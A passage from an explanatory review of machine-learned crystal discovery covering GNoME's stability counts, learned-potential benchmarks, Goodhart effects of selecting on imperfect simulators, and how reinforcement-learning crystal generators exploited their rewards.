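A graph network then estimated each candidate's energy. It represents every atom as a node, connects atoms less than 4 Å apart, and passes information between neighbours several times before outputting an energy for the whole crystal. The network was trained on relaxed crystals, but a swapped structure is not relaxed and usually has the wrong volume. Merchant and colleagues therefore ran the network on each candidate at 20 different volumes and kept the lowest energy. Taking the lowest energy compensates for the wrong volume, but it also favours any volume at which the network's estimate is too low. They used the median of ten networks to reduce the effect of any one network's mistakes. They sent candidates to DFT if their predicted energy was within 0.05 eV/atom of stability, generally choosing only the best structure for each composition.

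The other route began with a chemical formula and no structure. The rules for balancing charges were looser than usual. A second kind of network predicted stability from the formula alone, and if it placed a formula within 0.05 eV/atom of stability, a program generated 100 random arrangements of the atoms and relaxed them with DFT. Many of these calculations failed to converge, and for some formulas only a few finished.

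Merchant and colleagues then tested the candidates with DFT, added the results to the training data, and used the stable crystals as starting points for further swaps. They ran this cycle six times, and the hit rate, the share of tested candidates that were stable according to DFT, rose steadily.

| | Starting from structures | Starting from formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate at the start | Below 6% | Below 3% |
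| Hit rate after six rounds | Above 80% | 33% |
| Network's average error at the start | 0.021 eV/atom | 0.060 eV/atom |
| Network's average error at the end | 0.011 eV/atom | 0.040 eV/atom |

The formula network improved partly because Merchant and colleagues cleaned its training data by dropping formulas with fewer than ten finished calculations. When calculations had finished for only a few of a formula's 100 arrangements, the lowest energy among them was often far too high, since the search had probably missed the best structure.

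The hit rate measures how well the networks predicted DFT's results relative to the Materials Project's hull. A rate of 80% saves a great deal of computing, because four in five of the slow DFT calculations find what the researchers are looking for. But it doesn't measure how many of the crystals are really stable, because the networks learned from PBE, the same approximate functional that was later used to check their proposals. A prediction that reproduced an error in PBE would therefore count as a success.

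### From 2.2 million crystals to 381,000

The larger number includes every new crystal that lay below the hull of earlier work, without accounting for competition among the new crystals. In the imaginary system, a search that found both AB₂ and AB₃ would report two crystals below the old hull, but only AB₂ stays on the hull once both are included. When Merchant and colleagues added their own finds to the hull, 381,000 of the new crystals remained on it, or about one in six.

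Each count is correct for its own hull. In the public announcement, Merchant and Cubuk led with the 2.2 million crystals and called them "stable by current scientific standards". Most of these were already unstable relative to other crystals in the same announcement, though some may be close enough to the updated hull to count as metastable.

The number of stable crystals in WBM shrinks in the same way. Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues (2025) report in *A framework to evaluate machine learning crystal stability predictions* that about 33,000 of WBM's crystals lie below the Materials Project's hull, and about 20,000 remain once WBM's own crystals are added to the hull. They suggest that many of the crystals are repeated samples from the same new chemical systems. This may apply even more to GNoME, since a search that reuses its successes as starting points tends to return to the same systems.

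The updated hull is provisional too. GNoME's crystals displaced at least 5,000 entries that the Materials Project and OQMD had listed as stable, and Merchant and colleagues expect later work to displace some of theirs. The loss rate of four in ten for WBM crystals can't be applied directly to GNoME, because its hull was much larger than the Materials Project's. But GNoME made some of its largest gains among crystals with more than four elements, where the fewest competing crystals have been computed.

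Merchant and colleagues anticipated the objection that they were merely filling gaps in the hull. They compared the new four-element crystals with those in the Materials Project and found that both groups lay similar distances below their competitors. If the new crystals had been only barely stable, their distances would have been smaller, so this is some evidence in their favour. It cannot rule out missing competitors, because those would inflate the distances in both groups. As Prakash and colleagues put it, "A stability claim is only as good as its reference hull", and a crystal generator can learn to exploit sparse hulls.

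### The r2SCAN recheck and the 736 matches

Merchant and colleagues made two further checks. They first rechecked some of the crystals with r2SCAN, which took about five times as long to run as PBE. Of the two- and three-element crystals, 84% remained below the hull of their competitors, compared with 90% for similar materials in the Materials Project. Of the four-element crystals they tested, 86.8% remained stable.

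Most of the stability labels therefore do not depend on the choice of PBE. But if the tested crystals are typical, about 50,000 to 60,000 of the 381,000 would lose their label under r2SCAN. It is hard to say which functional is right about those, because r2SCAN is no more accurate than PBE when compounds compete only with other compounds. The recheck also could not reveal missing phases, because it only recalculated the energies of crystals people had already proposed.

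The other check used experimental data. In January 2023 the team searched the ICSD and found 4,235 entries whose compositions matched a GNoME crystal. They could read the structures of 4,180 of these entries, and 736 of those structures matched GNoME's. The public announcement attributed all 736 to outside laboratories working at the same time, but according to the paper, only 184 were new discoveries since the start of the project. Experimenters had presumably reported the other 552 earlier, in entries that had not yet been added to the computed databases.

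The matches are good evidence that the search can find real compounds, including ones absent from its starting data. The 736 matches make up 0.2% of the list, but that is not a success rate, because nobody has tried to make most of the rest and the ICSD does not record failed attempts. The matches are also not a random sample, because chemists choose what to make, often by analogy with known compounds.

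Fewer than one in five of the readable entries with the right composition also had the right structure. Merchant and colleagues regard their matching as conservative and their count of 736 as a lower bound. A failed match can mean that GNoME predicted the wrong structure, or that the algorithm did not recognise that two descriptions were of the same structure.

The team also looked at 3,182 compositions that the Materials Project had added since the 2021 snapshot. GNoME had found 2,202 of them, and the structures matched for 91% of those. This supports GNoME as a predictor of what other computational searches will find, but many Materials Project entries are themselves calculations, so a match there is weaker evidence about real materials than a match in the ICSD.

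### Learned potentials as verifiers

GNoME's screening networks predicted only a crystal's energy, and Merchant and colleagues used DFT to check every crystal they counted as stable. Many later projects do more of the checking with machine-learned potentials, which also predict the force on each atom and so can be used to relax a structure without DFT. MACE, Orb and UMA are three widely used families of "universal" potentials, which cover most of the periodic table.

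Tuga-FF, the potential that De Breuck and colleagues developed, shows how most of them work. The network looks at the distances and angles around each atom and assigns that atom a share of the energy. The shares add up to the total:

E = Σ εᵢ

The force on an atom is the rate at which this total falls as the atom moves.

One common training set, MPtrj, contains 1.58 million snapshots from DFT relaxations of 146,000 Materials Project compounds. A newer collection, OMat24, has more than 100 million structures, many of them deliberately distorted. Nearly all of this data uses PBE, so the potentials inherit PBE's errors.

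The potentials also inherit how each database ran its calculations. De Breuck and colleagues point out that most training data follows settings the Materials Project chose more than a decade ago. They estimate that about 3% of compounds have energies that are not converged to within 0.005 eV/atom. The treatment of many rare earths is outdated and gives wrong magnetic moments. The +U penalty applies only to some oxides and fluorides, so energies jump where a change in composition turns it on or off, and a network that represents energy as a smooth function has difficulty learning these jumps.

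De Breuck and colleagues trained one version of Tuga-FF on data with those settings and another on newer data without the jumps. They tested each version on WBM crystals calculated with the same settings as its training data. The average error was 0.020 eV/atom for the older settings and 0.0136 eV/atom for the newer ones. They conclude that the older settings impose a minimum error that no amount of training can remove.

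A potential adds its own errors. The best known is softening, in which the potential underestimates how fast the energy rises as atoms move away from their resting positions. This happens because most atoms in the training data are near those positions.

### Why a small average error still lets false positives through

Riebesell and colleagues created the benchmark Matbench Discovery to imitate a real search. A model may train on the Materials Project, and must then predict the DFT-relaxed energies of 215,488 WBM crystals from their unrelaxed structures. The benchmark compares each prediction with a fixed DFT hull from the Materials Project. DFT puts 32,942 of the crystals, about 15%, on or below that hull.

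The two most important measures of success are precision and recall. Precision is the share of the crystals a model accepts that are stable according to DFT. Recall is the share of the DFT-stable crystals that the model accepts. The F1 score combines the two and is high only when both are high.

An average error of 0.03 eV/atom is small compared with formation energies of several tenths of an eV or more. It will rarely make a crystal 0.2 eV/atom above the hull look stable, but it can easily do so for one only 0.02 eV/atom above. Candidates made by swapping elements in stable crystals are concentrated this close to the hull. Riebesell and colleagues plot a model's average error against distance from the hull and call the region where the error exceeds the distance the "triangle of peril".

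A model can have a smaller average error and still produce more false positives. CGCNN, an early graph network, has an average error of 0.138 eV/atom on the benchmark. A variant that also trained on slightly distorted crystals reduced this to 0.113, but its precision fell from 0.436 to 0.392. The variant's predictions clustered more tightly around the stability boundary, where a small error can change the label.

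All the models whose rankings Riebesell and colleagues plotted also overestimated the number of stable crystals, the worst by 133%. They suspect that the training data is the cause. The Materials Project contains an unusually high share of stable compounds, so a network trained on it may learn to predict low energies even for unstable arrangements of atoms. If so, training on more high-energy structures should reduce the overestimate.

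Because most candidates are unstable, even a low false-positive rate can let many unstable crystals through. MACE-MP-0, the first general-purpose MACE potential, correctly classified 88% of the crystals in the Matbench Discovery benchmark. The rates in the benchmark's *Crystal Stability Prediction Metrics* imply that it accepted about 26,000 stable crystals and about 19,000 unstable ones.

On the benchmark, a later potential, eSEN-30M-OAM, finds 92.3% of the stable crystals and wrongly accepts 1.3% of the unstable ones, for a precision of 0.93. If a search produced 100,000 candidates of which 1,000 were stable, the potential would, at the same rates, accept 923 stable crystals and 1,287 unstable ones, and its precision would be 0.42. Real rates would depend on how many unstable candidates were close to the hull, but any filter's acceptances are less trustworthy when a smaller share of the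 candidates is stable.

In the Alexandria project, finding crystals near the hull was much easier than finding crystals on it. Cavignac and colleagues used a network called ALIGNN to select the candidates with the smallest predicted distance to the hull. DFT calculations placed 98.2% of the selected crystals within 0.1 eV/atom of the hull, but only 27.4% on it.

Checking only the most promising candidates avoids much of the problem. eqV2 S DeNS, one of the strongest models in the 2025 paper, had a precision of 0.77 over all the crystals it accepted, but about 0.97 over the 10,000 it ranked as most stable. A group that publishes every crystal its model accepts loses this benefit.

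### The current leaderboard

In late November 2026, the online Matbench Discovery ranking listed 49 models. The table shows a selection. "Alexandria" here often means a subset of that database.

| Model | Date added | Training data | Average error (eV/atom) | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA-4.1-Max-OAM-PFT | October 2026 | MPtrj, OMat24, Alexandria, vibration data | 0.017 | 0.931 | 0.935 |
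| PET-OAM-XL | January 2026 | MPtrj, OMat24, Alexandria | 0.019 | 0.929 | 0.924 |
| eSEN-30M-OAM | March 2025 | MPtrj, OMat24, Alexandria | 0.018 | 0.928 | 0.925 |
| ORB v3 | April 2025 | MPtrj, OMat24, Alexandria | 0.024 | 0.904 | 0.905 |
| MACE-MPA-0 | December 2024 | MPtrj, Alexandria | 0.028 | 0.853 | 0.852 |
| eSEN-30M-MP | March 2025 | MPtrj | 0.033 | 0.804 | 0.831 |
| NequIP-GNoME | February 2024 | GNoME | 0.035 | 0.844 | 0.829 |
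| MACE-MP-0 | July 2023 | MPtrj | 0.057 | 0.577 | 0.669 |
| CHGNet | March 2023 | MPtrj | 0.063 | 0.514 | 0.613 |

Precision has improved greatly since 2023. CHGNet, which Nazarov and colleagues used as a training reward, is wrong about nearly half the crystals it accepts, while the leading model is wrong about 7%. Much of the gain comes from more training data. Adding the OMat24 and Alexandria datasets raised eSEN's precision from 0.80 to 0.93 with no change to the model's design.

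Progress at the top has slowed. NCCR MARVEL's *A new reference model for machine-learning–driven materials discovery* (2026) reports that PET-OAM-XL took first place early in 2026. It had dropped to eighth by late November, but its F1 is only 0.011 below the leader's, and eSEN-30M-OAM, from March 2025, scores about the same. The overall ranking also gives 40% of its weight to predictions of heat conduction and 10% to the accuracy of relaxed structures, so a model can climb without getting better at judging stability.

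All these scores use the Materials Project's hull from 2022. In De Breuck and colleagues' own benchmark, the same predictions from a version of MACE had a precision of 0.84 with the Materials Project hull and 0.75 with the Alexandria hull. A precision of 0.93 on the leaderboard would probably also fall if the leaderboard adopted a more complete hull.

### Tests outside the training data

WBM contains crystals made by altering Materials Project structures and calculated with the Materials Project's settings. High scores on WBM could partly reflect this resemblance to the training data. *How good are universal MLIPs for alloys?* (Hart and Pursley, 2026) avoided the problem by testing fourteen potentials on 1.45 million ordered alloys from AFLOW, a DFT database that none of the potentials had been trained on.

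Hart and Pursley first asked how well DFT databases agree with one another. AFLOW and Alexandria both use PBE, and for half of the crystals found in both, the formation energies differ by less than 0.006 eV/atom. A few much larger disagreements raise the average difference to 0.016 eV/atom, even after Hart and Pursley excluded those above 1 eV/atom. Gaps of 0.001 or 0.002 eV/atom between leading potentials are therefore too small to show which one is closer to the true PBE value.

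In the stability test, a crystal counted as stable if it lay within 0.025 eV/atom of AFLOW's hull. Each potential's hull was computed from that potential's own energies.

| Source of the energies | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| eqV2 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Alexandria (DFT) | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| eSEN | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| UMA | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Orb-v3 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| MACE-MPA | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| CHGNet | 0.31 | 0.84 |

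Every potential has higher recall than precision, so each accepts too many crystals, as did most of the models on Riebesell and colleagues' benchmark. eSEN, MACE-MPA and CHGNet all have lower precision here than on the leaderboard, but the two tests use different chemistry, thresholds and hulls, so the drop cannot be attributed entirely to unfamiliar data. Alexandria's row gives a useful limit, since even in this second DFT database, about 9% of the crystals listed as stable are not stable in AFLOW. eqV2 does slightly better, which means that it closely matches AFLOW's method of calculation, not that it is more accurate than DFT.

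Hart and Pursley also found a fault that could make thousands of stability verdicts wrong at once. For at least one element, UMA, eSEN and MACE-MPA each assigned the lowest energy to a structure that was not a sound bulk crystal. The pure elements are the end points of the hull, so a falsely low energy for one element makes its compounds look less stable than they are. For MACE-MPA, iron was one of the affected elements. Removing the bad structures cut MACE-MPA's average error from 0.048 to 0.033 eV/atom, and UMA's from 0.035 to 0.0285 eV/atom, without any change to the potentials.

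High pressure takes potentials further from the data they were trained on. De Breuck and colleagues tested five published potentials on crystals squeezed to as much as 150 gigapascals, about 1.5 million atmospheres. The potentials' average errors were between 0.056 and 0.068 eV/atom at 25 gigapascals, but ranged from 0.38 to nearly 5 eV/atom at 150. The MACE model was the most accurate of the five at ordinary pressure but only the third most accurate at 150 gigapascals. Its median error at that pressure was 0.2 eV/atom, but its mean error was 1.9 because the calculation broke down completely for a few crystals.

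More suitable training data largely removed the problem. Two versions of Tuga-FF performed equally well at ordinary pressure, so those results did not reveal how much they would differ at 150 gigapascals. At that pressure, the version that had also trained on compressed crystals had an average error of 0.021 eV/atom, compared with 0.069 for the other.

A search for unknown structures can produce ones unlike those a potential was trained on, even if the pressure doesn't change. *Performance of universal machine learning potentials in global optimization* (Marcial, Chaudhary et al., 2026) tested twelve potentials, including Orb-v3, eSEN and two versions of MACE, by using them to guide evolutionary searches. These searches repeatedly vary and select structures without starting from a known one. The potentials' ability to tell competing low-energy structures apart ranged from nearly as good as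 DFT to essentially useless. This is a harder test than WBM, where each candidate starts from a plausible structure.

Averages can also hide rare but severe failures. *FP-DeErr* (2026) tested UMA's forces on MatPES, whose DFT settings differ from those of OMat24, which is part of UMA's training data. UMA predicted the size of the force to within 0.01 eV/Å for 15% of atoms, which was among the better results. But for 0.65% of atoms it was wrong by more than 5 eV/Å, one of the highest rates among the potentials tested. These large errors did not appear on a sample from OMat24, so a user who tested UMA only on that kind of data would have missed them.

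The models rank differently on molecular crystals. *Benchmarking Universal Machine Learning Force Fields for Crystal Structure Prediction* (2026) relaxed crystals of energetic molecules, a class that includes explosives. MACE changed which atoms were bonded in 336 cases, while UMA failed only a few times. MACE had trained on inorganic materials. UMA's training data also included molecules, though not energetic crystals, so the test crystals were more like what it had trained on.

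Some failures are found only when someone looks for them. *MLIP Detective* (Okuno, Charoenphakdee and colleagues, 2026) presents an AI agent that proposes ways in which a potential might break physical rules, tests them with little compute and passes the most suspicious cases to human experts. The agent found that, for molecules containing oxygen or fluorine, MACE-MPA-0 sometimes predicts a higher energy when the molecule is attached to a surface than when the two are apart. It attributed this to the likely influence of the training data. Oxygen and fluorine are also the elements that trigger the +U penalty in the Materials Project's settings, so the jumps that De Breuck and colleagues describe may be responsible.

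One defence is to use several potentials and accept a crystal only when they agree. This works best if their errors differ. *LeMat-GenBench* (2025), a benchmark for crystal generators, uses Orb, UMA and MACE-MP together. It keeps MACE-MP, clearly the least accurate of the three, because Orb and UMA were both trained on OMat24 and their errors are partly correlated. When Orb and UMA both predict that a crystal is stable, the second prediction adds less evidence than an independent one would.

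## What optimisation does to an imperfect simulator

The benchmarks so far measure a simulator's errors over a fixed set of crystals. A search keeps only the crystals with the lowest computed energies, and a crystal is more likely to be among them if the simulator overestimates its stability. The errors among the chosen crystals are therefore worse, on average, than the errors measured on a benchmark. This happens even when nobody trains a model against the simulator.

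### The expected error of a selected crystal

Suppose a crystal's computed distance from the hull, c, is its true distance t plus an error e. Across all the candidates, t follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The error is also Gaussian, with mean zero and standard deviation s, and does not depend on t. Once the calculation has given a value for c, the probability of each possible t is proportional to

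exp[ −(t − μ)²/2σ² − (c − t)²/2s² ]

This is another Gaussian, because the exponent is quadratic in t. Its mean is an average of μ and c, weighted by how tightly each one pins down the answer:

E[t | c] = (μ/σ² + c/s²) / (1/σ² + 1/s²)

Its variance is 1/(1/σ² + 1/s²). Subtracting the expected true distance from c gives the expected error:

E[e | c] = (c − μ) · s²/(σ² + s²)

The expected error is zero for a crystal whose computed value is exactly average, and it grows in proportion to the value's distance from the average. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) use the same formula for scores given to language-model answers in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They call the effect "regressional Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

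Take candidates whose true distances average 0.20 eV/atom with a standard deviation of 0.10, and a simulator whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.05. These are round numbers, but not far-fetched. The average error of about 0.035 eV/atom that Kothakonda and colleagues found for compounds competing only with other compounds corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.044. If a crystal has a computed distance of −0.02, the weights are 1/0.10² = 100 and 1/0.05² = 400, so

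E[t | c] = (100 × 0.20 + 400 × (−0.02)) / 500 = +0.024 eV/atom

The standard deviation of t is now √(1/500), or about 0.045. The expected value is 0.54 standard deviations above the hull, so the crystal has about a 30% chance of really being on or below the hull. The label "stable" is therefore probably wrong, even though the simulator is unbiased and usually accurate to within a few hundredths of an electronvolt.

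The calculation is still useful because it raises the chance that the crystal lies on or below the hull from about 2%, the base rate among the candidates, to 30%. The crystal also has a 96% chance of lying within 0.1 eV/atom of the hull. Alexandria's search also found crystals near the hull far more reliably than crystals on it.

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. Each row below changes one of them.

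| Change | Expected true distance (eV/atom) | Chance of being on or below the hull |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.024 | 30% |
| The simulator's error is half as large (0.025) | −0.007 | 61% |
| The candidates average 0.30 instead of 0.20 | +0.044 | 16% |
| The computed distance is −0.10 instead of −0.02 | −0.040 | 81% |
| Every energy in this family of crystals is too low by 0.05 | +0.064 | 8% |

The third row shows the effect already seen with learned potentials, whose acceptances are less trustworthy when fewer of the candidates are stable.

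### Heavy-tailed and systematic errors

In the Gaussian case, a lower computed energy always means a lower expected true energy. This no longer holds if the simulator occasionally makes a huge error. Suppose one calculation in a thousand fails and makes its crystal look 0.5 eV/atom too stable, on top of the usual scatter. These failures account for about 0.03% of the crystals computed at −0.02 eV/atom, but about 96% of those computed at −0.30. The failed crystals at −0.30 have an expected true distance of +0.20, the same as a candidate picked at random. A researcher who started with the lowest computed energies would mostly be looking at failures.

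Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this. An error distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. If the errors are independent of true quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail than true quality does, raising the acceptance threshold without limit brings the expected quality of accepted items back to the average of the whole pool. If the errors are instead light-tailed and true quality has no upper limit, expected quality keeps rising.

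Few real crystalline compounds can lie far below a convex hull that people have explored thoroughly, so a computed energy far below such a hull is suspicious even without other evidence of error.

Whether a score's errors are independent of true quality also matters. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the score is correct on average at every level of true quality and its errors are light-tailed, but only middling items have errors. Selecting for very high scores then returns only middling items. Learned potentials plausibly have a similar weakness, since they tend to be least reliable on structures unlike their training data.

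Systematic errors also change the makeup of the list. Suppose a tenth of the candidates belong to a family whose computed energies are all 0.10 eV/atom too low. With the other numbers as before, that family supplies more than a third of the crystals computed to be on or below the hull. The fluorine correction discussed earlier could have this effect on fluorine-rich compounds, with an error more than three times as large for TbSmF₃₀.

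### GNoME was a selection process

GNoME's list came from selection on a very large scale. Merchant and colleagues trained its networks to predict DFT energies accurately, and they did not reward any generator for proposing crystals with low energies. The list's doubtful entries are therefore not examples of a generator learning to exploit a simulator.

Selection bias still applies to the list, and GNoME's six rounds could have strengthened it. Crystals that passed DFT became starting points for further substitutions, so a family with falsely low energies could have supplied more of the candidates in each round. But the substitution rules limited how much the bias could grow. Reinforcement learning can increase it further because it directly changes the model that generates the candidates.

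### Training a crystal generator on a reward

Prakash and colleagues give the most detailed account of a crystal generator learning to exploit its reward. Their generator, OMatG, had been trained on MP-20, a set of Materials Project crystals with up to 20 atoms per cell. It starts with a unit cell whose atoms have random positions and no assigned elements, then moves the atoms and reshapes the cell over 63 small steps. Along the way, it draws an element for each atom from predicted probabilities and cannot change it afterwards.

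Earlier reinforcement-learning methods for diffusion and flow generators of this kind either froze the choice of elements or influenced it indirectly. Prakash and colleagues trained it directly, with a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The generator makes 16 crystals from the same starting noise, and a program gives each one a reward r. The program then compares each crystal with its group:

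A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Crystals with a positive A did better than their group. For each atom, let q be the new probability of the element drawn, divided by its probability when the crystal was made. Training adjusts the generator to increase

min( q·A, clip(q, 0.8, 1.2)·A )

This makes the elements in better crystals more likely and those in worse crystals less likely. The clip removes the incentive to change a probability by more than about 20% before the next batch. Atomic positions and cell shapes get similar updates. The full run had 750 rounds of 64 crystals and took about eight hours on one Nvidia B200 processor.

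Because A is relative, training reinforces the best-scoring crystal in each group most, whatever the reason for its score. If a group's rewards are −0.3, −0.2, −0.2 and −0.1, the values of A are −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4, even if the best score comes from an error in the potential.

In its final form, the reward was

r = r_pen + c_occ (r_stab + r_creat − r_pen) + 0.4 r_mmd

- r_stab is the stability term. The program relaxes the crystal with the learned potential UMA and computes its energy above hull. The term is zero on or below the hull and falls to −1 at 1 eV/atom above it.
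- r_creat is 1 for a crystal that matches neither the training set nor an earlier crystal in the batch, and lower otherwise.
- c_occ is 1 until a composition appears more than three times in a group, and falls to 0 at six. This pulls the reward of repeated compositions towards r_pen, which is −1.
- r_mmd runs from 0 to 1 and favours crystals that bring the batch's mix of compositions closer to that of the training set.

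A new crystal on the hull with r_mmd = 0.5 earns 1.2. An equally new one 0.2 eV/atom above the hull earns 1.0.

### Five exploits and the changes that stopped them

Prakash and colleagues reached this formula after five earlier designs had failed. The first design rewarded crystals that moved little when relaxed, on the theory that a good structure is already near its resting position. The generator learned to make crystals that barely moved but had implausible energies. The researchers replaced this reward with one based on energy.

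The next reward tried was formation energy, and the generator shifted towards strongly bound fluorides. After 350 rounds, the share of crystals containing fluorine had risen from 14% to 91%, and the share containing ytterbium from 1% to 73%. The median formation energy was low, at −2.31 eV/atom, but the median crystal was 1.08 eV/atom above the hull because other fluorides were even more strongly bound. Rewarding closeness to the hull instead fixed the problem.

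At first this reward had no upper limit, so a crystal scored higher the further it lay below the hull. The generator moved into a narrow family of lithium–oxygen compositions that UMA placed far below its own hull. Prakash and colleagues attribute this to errors in the potential and to the small number of competing phases there. They set the stability term to zero for everything on or below the hull, so being further below it no longer increased the reward.

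The generator then drifted towards hulls with few reference phases, where a crystal is compared with few alternatives. Many of its proposals contained only oxygen and fluorine. The fluorine share rose from 11% to 59% over 750 rounds, despite a penalty for departing from the original generator's choice of elements. Checking with DFT would not have ruled out these crystals either. One of them, F₁₇O₃, was 0.073 eV/atom above the hull according to UMA and 0.086 according to DFT, so it counts as metastable by both methods. UMA's energy was close to DFT's, but the hull had too few reference phases for the distance above it to mean much.

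To stop this, the researchers withheld credit from any crystal with fewer than 12 reference phases on or very near the hull for its elements, setting A to zero and leaving the crystal out of the group average. They called this abstention because a sparse hull makes a stability claim unreliable but doesn't show that it is false. In the run with abstention, the fluorine share fell from 12% to 7%.

The fifth exploit came from abstention. Training makes below-average crystals less likely, but abstention exempted crystals on sparse hulls, so the generator drifted towards them. Their share of its output rose from 19% to 58%, and nearly all of the growth came from crystals of a single element. Abstention always applied to these crystals because few phases of any one element lie near the hull. Repacked elements such as magnesium still passed the mSUN tests, because their energies are close to those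 of the normal metals and no database entry matches the packing. They made up 53.5% of the run's mSUN set.

The final guard gives single-element crystals a stability term of −1 instead of exempting them from it, which cut their share to 0.4%. The exploit came from the training, not just from a tendency of the original generator. A second generator, pretrained on the much larger Alexandria database, had no single-element crystals in its mSUN set before reinforcement learning and 104 per 1,000 crystals afterwards. The loophole also extends beyond one benchmark, since MatterGen's evaluation code accepted 16 of the first 20 repacked elements as stable, unique and novel.

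The same penalty applies to any crystal more than 0.1 eV/atom below the hull, because such a value is taken as a sign that the potential has failed. This is sensible where the hull is well explored, but it would also penalise a real discovery of that size.

Scoring a crystal when the reference data are missing is a general problem. *SVGym (SciVerseGym)* (Cao, 2026) presents software for training and testing crystal searches, in which stability makes up 80% of the default reward. If the reference phases are unavailable, the software reports no hull distance and sets the stability term to zero. This avoids inventing a number, but as the abstention exploit shows, a generator can learn to favour even a neutral score if the alternatives score worse.

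### How much the trained generator improved

Prakash and colleagues tested each method on 2,500 crystals with LeMat-GenBench. This benchmark counts a crystal as metastable if at least two of the benchmark's three potentials place it within 0.1 eV/atom of the hull. In the table, a well-referenced hull has at least 12 reference phases on or very near it. The column for well-referenced hulls combines the reported mSUN rates and shares on sparse hulls.

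| Method | mSUN | mSUN on well-referenced hulls | Single elements, as a share of mSUN | SUN crystals in 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original OMatG | 13.4% | 10.5% | 2.1% | 8 |
| Best-of-N selection | 7.7% | 7.7% | 0% | 72 |
| Training with elements frozen | 9.8% | 8.6% | 0.4% | 9 |
| Training without the single-element guard | 37.6% | 13.8% | 53.5% | not given |
| Training with the full reward | 45.5% | 34.8% | 0.4% | 7 |
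| Chemeleon2 with its own reward | 36.6% | 33.7% | 1.0% | 36 |
| Chemeleon2 with the full reward above | 43.7% | 42.8% | 0% | 52 |

The headline rate rose from 13.4% to 45.5%. It also more than tripled on well-referenced hulls, so most of the gain does not depend on missing competitors. Without the single-element guard, however, nearly all of the apparent improvement was on sparse hulls.

Training did not increase the number of crystals that met the stricter SUN standard, which was 8 before and 7 after. The reward probably explains this. Moving a crystal from 0.07 eV/atom above the hull to the hull adds only 0.07 to the reward, while being new can add as much as 1, so once the generator was near the hull it could gain little reward by moving closer. The share of its output that passed the benchmark's basic structural checks also fell, from 94% to 70%.

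Much of the output seems to be alloys. The average formation energy rose from −0.733 to −0.055 eV/atom, so the typical crystal is barely more stable than its separate elements. Of the 22 crystals from the final generator that the researchers checked with DFT on well-referenced hulls, 19 contain only metals, and several, such as Nd₈TmY, are mixtures of rare earths. Chemically similar metals often mix with little change in energy, so many arrangements of them will fall within 0.1 eV/atom of the hull. Such a crystal can pass the test without being a distinct compound that a chemist could isolate.

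The researchers ran two controls to find out where the gain came from. For best-of-N selection, they drew 47,795 crystals from the original generator, about as many as were scored during the full training run, and kept the 2,500 that scored best on stability. Only 7.7% of these counted as mSUN, mostly because the others were already known. This shows that selecting for stability alone leads back to known compounds. Selection that also tested for novelty could have filled all 2,500 places with mSUN crystals, since the pool should have contained roughly 6,400 of them at the original generator's rate of 13.4%.

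The other control froze the elements, trained only the positions and cell shapes, and reached 9.8%. This suggests that learning which elements to combine produced most of the gain. However, this control also dropped the novelty and diversity terms from the reward, which may explain part of the difference.

DFT agreed with UMA on 63 of 67 metastability claims on well-referenced hulls, including 20 of 22 for the final generator. The two methods' energies differed by 0.016 eV/atom on average. This is good evidence that the gain did not come mainly from errors in UMA. DFT energies were 0.010 eV/atom higher on average, the direction expected after selecting on UMA's energies. Agreement only required both methods to put a crystal on the same side of the 0.1 eV/atom threshold. Co₁₀Ho counted as a match because both values were above it, although UMA gave 0.101 eV/atom and DFT gave 0.283. The DFT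 calculations used PBE and a hull built from the same reference data, so they could not detect errors in PBE or phases missing from that data.

Prakash and colleagues also point out that their reward and the benchmark overlap, since both measure novelty and uniqueness, use UMA, and rely on the same reference data for the hull. Without the novelty and uniqueness term, training still reached 39.3%, achieving about 80% of the full gain. UMA's role is harder to separate because it is one of the benchmark's three potentials, and Orb, which shares some of UMA's training data, can supply the second vote.

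### Chemeleon2 and MatInvent

*Guiding Generative Models to Uncover Diverse and Novel Crystals via Reinforcement Learning* (Park and Walsh, 2025) presents Chemeleon2, the other generator in the table. It is also trained with GRPO, with rewards for stability, novelty and diversity. The generator works on a compressed numerical description of a crystal, and a separate network, which stays fixed during this training, turns that description into atoms. Prakash and colleagues suggest that this network explains why Chemeleon2 rarely produces single-element crystals, even though its reward does not rule them out. The network's own training data contained few such crystals. The protection is incomplete, since one released set of 10,000 crystals has 87 single-element entries that count as mSUN, 28 of them copies of the same potassium packing.

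When Park and Walsh removed the diversity reward, the generator converged on nearly identical compositions and varied only the atomic positions and cell dimensions. These small variations counted as unique and novel. With the reward, mSUN rose from 15.9% to 61.3% for a model trained on a large dataset, and from 7.6% to 26.0% for one trained on MP-20. These figures come from their own test, which scores crystals without relaxing them. The same MP-20 model scored 36.6% on LeMat-GenBench, so mSUN rates from different papers are not comparable.

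Swapping the rewards separated the effect of the reward from that of the generator. OMatG reached only 18.6% with Chemeleon2's reward, while Chemeleon2 improved to 43.7% with the new reward. If only well-referenced hulls count, Chemeleon2 with the new reward still beats OMatG with the same reward, by 42.8% to 34.8%. It also produced 52 SUN crystals, compared with 7. Each swap was run only once, so small differences may be chance.

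MatInvent gives the potential a more limited role. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating inverse materials design using generative diffusion models with reinforcement learning*, start from MatterGen and try to steer it towards a chosen property. In each round they relax the new crystals with a learned potential and keep only those that are unique, novel and within 0.1 eV/atom of the hull. Only these receive a reward, which depends on the target property and is lower for repeated compositions. They then train the model on the half with the highest rewards, along with some good crystals from earlier rounds.

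In most of these tasks, lower energy doesn't improve a crystal's score once it has passed the filter, so they lack the incentive that led OMatG to the lithium–oxygen compositions. Training can still favour crystals that pass the filter by mistake if they also score well on the property.

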